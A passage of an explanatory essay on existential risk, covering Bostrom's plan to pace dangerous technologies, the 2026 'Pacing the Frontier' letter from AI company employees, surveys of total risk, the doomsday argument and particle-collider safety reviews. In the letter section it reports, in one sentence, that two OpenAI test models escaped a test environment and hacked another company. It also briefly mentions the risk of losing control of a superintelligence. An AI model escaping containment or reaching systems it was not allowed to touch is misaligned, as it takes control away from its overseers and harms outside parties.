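| 2034 | 2036 | 2 | about 4% |
| 2040 | 2030 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the world has the same two technologies by 2040. The main appeal of Bostrom's proposal is that modestly delaying one and modestly speeding up the other removes most of the risk, without anyone having to enforce a permanent ban. For biotechnology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

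The proposal still required coercion. Bostrom considered a case in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, and dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a defence against them. He wanted an international coalition to restrict and monitor assemblers until the defence was ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, the coalition should use or threaten force, even if that country had attacked nobody. More's worry about enforcement applies to this plan at least as well as to Joy's.

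It is also often unclear which technologies are protective. Researchers may have to alter a virus to test whether a vaccine still works against it, and the Fink report singled out this kind of experiment for review. The nanomachines in Drexler's shield would themselves be formidable weapons. Bostrom wrote that advances which help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, but advantageous when made by countries "we identify as responsible". Every government is likely to consider itself responsible. Better masks and disease sensors, however, are of little use to an attacker, so a government can fund them without settling the hard cases.

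No one can reliably predict the order in which technologies will arrive, either. Bostrom wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help to build defences against replicators, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, since we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. That advice made more sense if molecular assemblers were coming soon. They have not arrived, so one of his main reasons for haste is now much weaker, and more time to learn how to control a superintelligence looks more valuable.

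### Pacing AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies took up the same argument about their own work in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this research.

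The first signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, written for CNN, noted that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The headline went further than the letter, which asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed this difference and complained that many opponents ignored it. He also quoted a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn figures, that the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior people were worried, but not that most employees were.

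Pacing is closer to Bostrom's general method than to Joy's relinquishment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that society might need time to "harden around these new capability levels". This would delay the danger until the defences are ready, although in 2002 Bostrom had wanted superintelligence sooner. People in the industry disagreed about what counts as a defence. Open models, which anyone can download, give attackers more tools, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that they give cybersecurity defenders more tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

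The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the main criticisms of the letter. Critics suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, or rules that would protect them from competitors. They also called the signatories naive about China and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pressed the last point in September, after Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead and pace the frontier". Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because a slowdown benefits companies already ahead.

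Sacks was partly right. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had already paused training on its newest model for a little more than two weeks. But a company that stopped for two years would probably lose its lead, so the signatories wanted a common effort. Amodei asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that rivals could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for them before adopting safety measures. Burry's suspicion is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether their systems are dangerous, and everyone else may need a rule even if those companies profit from it.

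China poses the old problem of a country that refuses to join. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". In a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, which by then had 1,386 signatories, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever commented that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

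In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Others wanted to stop first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China's leaders proved determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to them.

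Such a deal would need inspections, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts favoured a deal modelled on nuclear arms control. The comparison suits AI better than it suited the technologies Joy had in mind. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are much easier to find than a small biology laboratory. But once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, inspectors cannot recall it, and people can copy it as freely as Joy feared they would copy knowledge.

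## The surveys that put all the threats together

Joy had warned about three technologies, but other writers tried to cover every danger to humanity and judge the total risk. The philosopher John Leslie did so in 1996 and Bostrom in 2002. The astronomer Martin Rees followed with *Our Final Century* (2003), and Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, with *Catastrophe* (2004).

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science-fiction writer, had collected disasters earlier in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which Beard and Torres call the first book-length non-fiction treatment of the subject. Asimov sorted catastrophes by how much they would destroy: the universe, the solar system, the Earth, human life, or only civilisation. The book therefore starts with the slow death of the universe and reaches war and exhausted resources much later. He thought that we could avoid the disasters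 that might come soon, and that the unavoidable ones were very far off. He gave no figure for the total risk, and he wrote seven years before Drexler described the assembler.

### Four lists

Leslie (1996), in *The End of the World*, gave the newer technologies a much more central place. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review in Times Higher Education by the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell, reproduces Leslie's list of 23 threats. Leslie separated the risks that people already recognised, such as nuclear war, pollution and disease, from those they often overlooked, which he divided into natural and man-made disasters. The natural disasters include a nearby supernova, and the man-made ones include accidents with nanotechnology or computers, as well as hostile aliens. Both groups end with "something-we-know-not-what".

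Leslie also included risks from philosophy. Some ethical theories imply that the end of all intelligent life would not be a tragedy, because people who never exist cannot have a right to be born. He thought these theories would threaten survival if people listened to philosophers.

Leslie's estimates of timing differed from Bostrom's. In *The end is nigh*, a newspaper article published just before the book, Leslie (1996) guessed that gray goo was another two or three centuries away. He considered ordinary computers the main technological danger of the near future, because they helped control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down. He also reported that several AI researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced us all.

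Rees wrote as a scientist warning the public, mainly about what a few people might do with biotechnology, by mistake or as terrorism. He also covered nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, physics experiments and natural hazards. Posner sorted catastrophes into natural events, scientific accidents, other unintended results of human activity, and deliberate attacks. He then applied cost-benefit analysis, even where nobody knew the probability. One of his methods was to work backwards from what a government spent to the probability its spending implied. In an invented example, a government that spends $4 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $400 trillion is acting as though the annual chance were about one in 100 million, whatever the true probability is. A voter who thinks the danger is greater has a reason to ask for more spending.

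| Survey | Dangers it stresses | How it sorts them | Stated probability | How the author reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | War, pollution, disease, new technologies, physics experiments | Recognised or overlooked, then natural or man-made | About 30% for extinction within five centuries | Judgement, raised by an argument about our place in the order of human births |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Nanotechnology, nuclear war, superintelligence, engineered pathogens | By outcome, then by cause | At least 25% for an existential disaster, with no deadline | Judgement, after reviewing each danger and some general arguments |
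| Rees, 2003 | Misuse of biotechnology, laboratory accidents, other new technologies | Natural hazards, error and terror | About 50% that present civilisation will not survive the century | Judgement |
| Posner, 2004 | Asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change, bioterrorism | Natural, accidental, otherwise unintended, deliberate | None, but "greater than is commonly supposed" | Cost-benefit analysis of particular dangers |

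### Bostrom's map

Bostrom described a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity together give six categories, which he illustrated with these examples.

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A thief steals your car | You die in a car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
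| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

"Terminal" covers more than death. A lifetime in prison is terminal for one person because it permanently takes away most of the life they hoped to live. An "endurable" disaster can still be severe. Bostrom put a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade in that category, because humanity could eventually recover from them. Placing a danger in the grid also takes a judgement about facts. Leslie thought the loss of the ozone layer might be fatal, because sunscreen can't protect the world's plants and animals.

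Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four classes according to how they end:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on, but people never become "posthuman", meaning technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives. Civilisation might collapse, for example, after people have used up the easily mined coal and metals that survivors would need to rebuild it.
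- **Shrieks:** posthumans arise, but they realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Whimpers are the least familiar of these. Bostrom's main example was evolution among minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that minds that only work multiply by 10% a year, while minds that also make time for music and friendship multiply by 9%. If both start in equal numbers, the workers outnumber the others by about 9,000 to one after a thousand years. Music and friendship have almost vanished as a share of activity, although nobody has attacked anyone. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a single authority over the whole civilisation, which could, for instance, tax the minds that only work. Yet he also listed a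 misguided and unshakeable world government as a possible cause of a crunch, so preventing a whimper in this way could lead to a crunch.

### The order of the bangs

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
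5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (gray goo)
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

He put the misuse of nanotechnology first because he expected destructive replicators to come before any worldwide defence against them. Even with defences, two rival states might race to build up their arsenals, and each would have a strong incentive to strike first. He was less sure that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but he counted it as an existential risk because we cannot rule out that it would.

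The third entry comes from Bostrom's "simulation argument". If future civilisations run enough detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost all minds like ours will be simulated, and we should take seriously the possibility that we are among them. If we are, whoever runs the simulation could switch it off. Bostrom admitted that some readers would find this frivolous compared with nuclear war, but he thought it dishonest to leave it out unless someone had refuted the argument.

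Asteroids rank near the bottom even though they are the best-documented danger. Extinction would probably take a body 3 to 10 kilometres across, and those hit far less often than the smaller ones that could cause a global catastrophe, which arrive about once in 500,000 years. None of the nine entries ranked above asteroids has a comparable figure.

Bostrom ranked natural dangers low partly because our species has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. If they had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. He cautioned that people can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, however rare such planets are, and he left open how much this weakens the inference. At most, a long record of survival shows that natural dangers are small, so it does not help decide whether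 nanotechnology should rank above nuclear war.

That part of the order was a matter of judgement, and Bostrom offered it as a starting point for discussion. In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods complain that he ranked the dangers without calculating any probabilities, which is true. They also find it curious, after the coronavirus pandemic of 2020, that he placed natural disease so low. That criticism is weaker, because he was ranking causes of extinction and the pandemic came nowhere near causing that. A better test of his ranking is the "good-story bias" he warned of in the same paper, which leads people to overrate disasters that would make a good film and underrate dull ones. His top-ranked danger was tiny robots devouring the biosphere, which makes a better story than most disasters.

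### Why nobody can learn from the last disaster

Engineers made cars and chemical plants safer largely by studying accidents. Bostrom argued that this approach fails for existential risks, because a disaster would either leave nobody to learn from it or cause a permanent loss. People would have to foresee new dangers and pay to prevent them before any disaster had shown they were real.

He gave further reasons to think that we would handle such risks badly. Our fears, moral rules and institutions developed in response to disasters that many people survived, so they may be a poor guide to a different kind of disaster. Safety from extinction is also a global public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. If a programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, a country that receives 5% of the benefit gains only $5 billion and would lose money by paying for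 the programme alone.

His last reason is that the loss of future generations adds to the harm, and how much it adds depends on whether we discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit two centuries away counts for about 1/370 of the same benefit today, while with no discounting it counts in full.

People can still learn something about the worst disasters by trial and error if milder ones happen first, a qualification that Bostrom partly made in a footnote. Small asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones occur, and a laboratory can learn something about a pathogen that might kill millions from one that escapes and kills ten people. But people cannot wait for the worst case to learn from it, and most of the dangers on his list had no milder version to study.

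From this Bostrom drew a rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Extinction is possible whatever we do; for example, a physical catastrophe that began in a distant galaxy might reach us at any moment. The worst case is therefore much the same for every action. Bostrom joked that under maximin we should all start partying, because the right action would be whatever is best if the end is coming anyway.

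Maxipok avoids that result, but it ignores all differences between okay outcomes. Suppose policy A leaves a 10.1% chance of existential disaster and otherwise brings peace, while policy B lowers the chance to 10% but leads to a war that kills a billion people before civilisation recovers. Maxipok favours B, since recovery counts as an okay outcome. Few people would accept the rule without qualification, and Bostrom acknowledged that it is not absolutely valid and that there are other moral aims.

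### Whose potential?

Since Bostrom defined the harm as lost potential, his list includes some futures in which nobody suffers. If people gave up the search for new technology and lived in peace and good health for a million years, this would count as a "crunch", because they would never become posthuman. Bostrom accepted that consequence and concluded that without technology our chance of avoiding an existential disaster would be nil, because failing to develop advanced technology would itself be one.

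A different view of what is desirable would change the list again. Bostrom observed that many people now alive would like to become posthuman. He did not try to settle whether fulfilling that wish is a large part of what makes a future good. If it is, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died before it came.

Schuster and Woods object that such a definition makes a posthuman future obligatory, when it should be one possibility among others. Someone who thinks a good life needs no enhancement has no reason to call the peaceful million years a catastrophe. The bare definition of an existential risk could avoid this objection if "potential" means whatever later generations come to value, but the definition of a crunch cannot, because it explicitly mentions posthumanity. Bostrom acknowledged that shrieks have a similar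 problem, since nobody can identify one without first knowing what is desirable.

The objection is much weaker against the bangs. Most people think human extinction would be terrible, whatever they think of enhancement, and Bostrom considered a bang much more likely than a crunch. But even counting a bang as a disaster depends on a value judgement. Bostrom pointed out that extinction would not be a disaster if it were better not to exist, an opinion that Leslie had included in his list of threats.

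### The doomsday argument

Leslie's probability depends partly on the doomsday argument, which does not refer to any particular danger. According to *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, the cosmologist Brandon Carter discovered the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie became its best-known advocate.

Suppose an urn contains either ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a hundred, numbered 1 to 100, and you draw number 3. That draw was ten times as likely if the urn held ten balls, so you should be more confident than before that it did. Leslie reasoned about the order of human births in the same way, as if each person had drawn a number.

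Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets out the calculation. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that humanity either dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion births in all, or lasts so long that the total reaches 200 trillion, and that you begin by thinking these equally likely. If you could equally well have had any place in the order, the chance of having your actual place is one in 200 billion in the short history and one in 200 trillion in the long one. It is a thousand times greater in the short history. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

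probability of the short history = (1/2 × 1,000) ÷ (1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 1) = 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

Even someone who began with only a 1% probability for the short history would end with about 91%.

The standard objection is that you are also more likely to exist if more people exist. The long history contains a thousand times as many people as the short one, so your existence multiplies its odds relative to the short one by a thousand. This exactly cancels the effect of your early place in the order, so the probability goes back to 50% and we learn nothing about our prospects from the argument.

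Olum defends the objection with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie would put the probability of heads at 99%. Olum compares the case to an experiment in which a scientist tosses the coin to decide whether to pick ten or a thousand volunteers at random from a very large pool. Being picked at all is evidence that she picked a thousand, and your low room number cancels that evidence, so heads and tails are equally likely. The answer would be 99% only if she had promised to pick you however the coin landed, and Olum sees no reason to think that anyone was guaranteed to exist.

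Leslie replied that we should consider only the chance of living this early given that we were born. Mark Greenberg quotes and rejects this reply in *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books. He argues that the comparison with the urn works only if you could have been born at any point in history and would certainly have existed even in the short history. But most of the people in the long history would never exist in the short one, so someone who could have been any of them would not be certain to exist in it. Bostrom offered a different defence in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He argued that anyone who treats their own existence as evidence for a larger population should also be almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains an enormous number of observers, which is hard to believe too.

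Philosophers have not settled the matter. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, complains that the usual formulations have so many problems that it is hard to reach the general questions they are supposed to raise. Bostrom thought that the argument might be sound in theory but that some of its conditions do not hold in our case, so his 25% figure does not depend on it. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a much less alarming result from a related argument about time. Olum reports that if we are living at a random moment in the history of a species that is 200,000 years old, there is a 95% chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. By the same reasoning, the chance that it will end within five centuries is about a quarter of one per cent.

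Leslie applied the argument at less than full strength. In his newspaper article he said that it had raised his estimate of the risk over the next five centuries from about 5% to 40%. That multiplies the odds by about 13, whereas multiplying them by a thousand, as in Olum's example, would have raised his estimate to 98%. He may have held back because chance could leave the future open, in which case there may be no fact yet about how many people will ever live. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) describes a weakened form of the argument that allows for this.

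### Three figures that measure different things

Leslie gave a different number in the book he published a month after the article. He felt "inclined to say" that the chance of surviving five centuries was perhaps as high as 70%, which leaves a risk of about 30%. Bracewell objected that Leslie had discussed the separate dangers at length and then declined to combine them. Leslie's reason was that the total risk cannot exceed 100%. That limit doesn't prevent combining them, because independent risks never combine to more than 100%. Risks of 60% and 70%, for example, combine to 88%.

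Bostrom described how such a calculation might go but did not carry it out either. His "subjective opinion" was that a figure below 25% would be misguided and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. In a later essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he listed his figure alongside those of Leslie and Rees, and acknowledged that any attempt to quantify existential risk involves a great deal of subjective judgement.

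The three estimates of 25%, 30% and 50% cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. If the danger is constant, Leslie's 30% over five centuries is about 7% per century. Rees's 50% is for a single century, and if that risk continued for five centuries, the chance of surviving them all would be only about 3%. Bostrom set no time limit for his 25%, which would be about 13% per century over two centuries, or about 0.3% per century over ten thousand years.

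They also describe different outcomes. Leslie meant extinction, Bostrom also included crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and Rees meant the end of our present civilisation, which many people might survive. If one such collapse in ten led to extinction, Rees's figure would imply a 5% risk of extinction per century, slightly below Leslie's rate. The two could therefore have nearly agreed about extinction, even though Leslie's figure was 30% and Rees's was 50%.

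None of them showed a calculation that others could check, and confident judgements about such matters have gone badly wrong. Bostrom repeats a report that John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was "absolutely certain" there would be a nuclear war and everyone would die in it. Beard and Torres think Rees's figure has little scientific value, though they credit it with drawing scholars and the public to the subject.

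## Can a threat with no track record be assessed?

Leslie, Bostrom and Rees relied on judgement for their totals. In 1999 physicists attempted a more rigorous assessment of a single imagined disaster, the destruction of the Earth by a particle accelerator. No accelerator had ever caused such a disaster, but collisions similar to those in an accelerator had been happening in nature for billions of years. The danger therefore had less of a track record than asteroid impacts but more than a hostile superintelligence, which has none.

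### A natural record of an imagined disaster

In July 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. That month the physicist Frank Wilczek remarked in *Scientific American* that physicists took seriously the idea that such collisions might produce "strangelets", small lumps of a new kind of matter. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he called a disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety soon spread through the media. Four physicists, including Wilczek, then reviewed the danger for Brookhaven.

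In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways the collider might cause a catastrophe. It might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. If the vacuum we live in is not the most stable one possible, the collider might start a change to a more stable one, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might produce a negatively charged strangelet, which would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

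They dismissed the black hole by calculation, since gravity in these collisions would be far too weak. For the vacuum they could also use evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. Cosmic rays have been colliding throughout the history of the universe, and about 10⁴⁷ of their collisions, in the region from which an effect could have reached us, were comparable to the collider's. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If none of the natural collisions set off a disaster, the chance that the machine would do so is at most roughly

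2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

A long run of harmless collisions works like a base rate, even though it includes no disasters. It puts an upper limit on the danger, which may be zero.

Strangelets were harder to rule out. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that, over billions of years, the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ cosmic-ray collisions between iron nuclei at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision produces flies onwards at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up before it came to rest. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

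Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a natural process without this gap. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets they made would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. A galaxy like ours has only a few supernovae per thousand years. Dar and colleagues calculated from this rate that a single collision in RHIC had less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of producing a dangerous strangelet. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of producing one is below two in a billion per year, or two in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life.

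This limit also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted more than about a ten-millionth of a second might do harm at Brookhaven, but those made in space would decay long before they reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues replied that anyone who allows arbitrarily bad physics can escape any limit. They relied mainly on theory, which implied that every step towards a dangerous strangelet was unlikely, and treated the cosmic rays as supporting evidence.

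### How small is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought both groups had misjudged what their numbers meant. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), he multiplied the limits by the world's population of about six billion. The limit of two in 100 million over ten years allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit from the Moon, one in 100,000, allows for 60,000. Brookhaven would never have got permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so he concluded that a limit this size did not provide enough reassurance by itself.

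Álvaro De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd". But Kent's conclusion follows if the deaths of many people together are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and if society should not treat gambles with lives more lightly than certain losses of life. Kent added that 120 is an upper limit, not a forecast. If current theory is right, the expected number of deaths is zero.

For a standard to compare with, he turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that might kill about five people. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. To keep the expected deaths from a world-ending accident equally low, its probability has to stay below

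5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 6,000,000,000, or about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Dar and colleagues had calculated a limit about two million times higher. As Kent partly conceded, the comparison leaves out what society gains from physics. A small chance of a great discovery could justify a somewhat higher risk, but it could not make the risk negligible, which is what the reviewers had first called it.

Their first version said that even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such remarks and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that they also now accepted that unlucky properties of strangelets could invalidate every limit based on observation. But as Kent understood it, the government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version. In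 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone reviewed the experiment.

An older case shows how easily people can come to trust an unsupported number. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found no such probability in the wartime analysis, which gave physical reasons why the reaction would not spread. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

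### Survivors see only survival

The cosmic-ray argument starts from the fact that the Earth, the Moon and the stars still exist. In 2002, Bostrom had cautioned, when discussing natural dangers, that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's own survival is poor evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied this caution to particle accelerators in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*

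One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived to notice. The other planets have not collapsed into strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. This works for black holes and strangelets, but not for vacuum decay, because it would spread at the speed of light and reach us at the same moment as the light that showed it.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If any region of space had a constant chance of destruction, and destruction came on average once in a billion years, a region would be only about a fifty-fifth as likely to last nine billion years as five billion. Almost all observers would then live on planets that formed early, and we would be very unusual. By comparing such predictions with estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and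 Bostrom found with 99.9% confidence that these catastrophes happen less than once in about a billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven review's finding that accelerators are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, which gives a limit of one in a trillion per year for accelerators.

Kent disputed both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, Kent observed, so a planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its next few billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's formation date therefore can't be used to estimate how often asteroids strike. This objection is correct for asteroids and strangelets. It is much weaker for vacuum collapse, the scenario for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument, because a collapse would prevent later planets from forming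 in the region it destroyed.

His second objection is more serious. On the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, accelerators are only ten times less likely than nature to set off a catastrophe. The limit then becomes one in ten billion per year, or 0.6 expected deaths a year in a population of six billion, instead of 0.006.

Despite these doubts, physicists had found a natural process that resembled the one they worried about. Tegmark and Bostrom stated that their limit does not apply to engineered microbes or nanotechnology, because those dangers arise only after somebody has developed the technology. Observing old stars cannot show how often civilisations lose control of superintelligent machines, unless one accepts Hanson's much more speculative inference from the apparent emptiness of space.

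### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when one drops that assumption. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is

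(one in a billion × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or just over one in a million.

Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake, and the total is a thousand times higher than the figure in the report.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If a flawed argument left only a one in a million chance of disaster, the total would be about two in a billion, hardly different from the original one in a billion. Something is not dangerous just because a proof of its safety has a flaw. Ord and colleagues admitted that the chance of disaster given a flaw is usually the hardest number to estimate, but they argued that anyone who reports a risk of "one in a billion" has assumed, without saying so, that this number is tiny as well.

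There is better evidence about how often experts make mistakes. A statistical study of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some errors are simple slips. Hospitals get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Others come from a flawed model. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, instead of the expected four to eight million, because its designers had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. A whole theory can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

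The paper on strangelets and supernovae needs about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the annual risk it was supposed to establish. Tegmark and Bostrom did find a gap in the argument, after RHIC had been running for five years. Such a flaw need not be alarming, since the risk was still very small once the argument was repaired.

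By 2008 the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to start, and the main worry was black holes. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had helped write a new safety analysis, had avoided giving a probability of disaster in print. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that in a talk at Oxford he gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that confident that an argument is free of error. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given that flaw were also one in a million, the combined probability would be about 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times his figure.

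Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without further argument. Many physicists would probably find 0.15% absurdly high, since a dangerous black hole could form only through several unknown and unlikely processes. But that is itself a further argument, and somebody should write it down so that critics can examine it.

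Having several independent arguments reduces the problem. The Geneva analysis offered three. The first was that small black holes would evaporate. The second was that, if they did not, they would probably lack the electrical properties that would make the collider more dangerous than cosmic rays. Even if both arguments failed, the analysis showed that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can see. A single mistake is much less likely to invalidate all three arguments than just one, though all three use some of the same physics.

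Ord and colleagues argued that this reasoning doesn't forbid every act that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel. They also applied the reasoning to themselves. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion was right, a 10% chance that the risk was one in a million would bring the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

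The chance that an argument is wrong matters most when its calculation gives an extreme answer. If somebody claims to have shown that a disaster is 99.9999% certain, doubt about the argument lowers the probability, just as it raises the physicists' figures. Such doubt hardly changes an estimate of 10%, which is roughly the figure people give for artificial intelligence. The problem with those estimates is that there was never a calculation to check.

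*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that threats with and without a track record differ only in degree. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support their warning. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to estimate the risk from superintelligence. But the shuttle engineers could inspect seals from earlier flights, and that difference matters in deciding how much to trust the estimate.

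### "If" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) thought that some speculation did not deserve attention. He described a pattern in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present". The first half of a sentence introduces a mere possibility, and the second half treats it as something that demands action now. His clearest example concerns ageing. If we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. From this, some enthusiasts slide to the claim that anybody who doubts research into immortality today is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

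Nordmann was writing mainly about human enhancement, and he criticized both its opponents and its supporters. The pattern he described also fits some warnings about extinction. Drexler tried to show that assemblers were physically possible, and readers who began by asking what would happen if one escaped could end up debating how to defend the planet from it. Nordmann distinguished what the laws of nature permit from what people can build. He also thought that people have a limited amount of ethical concern, so those who devote it to remote futures have less for technologies that already exist.

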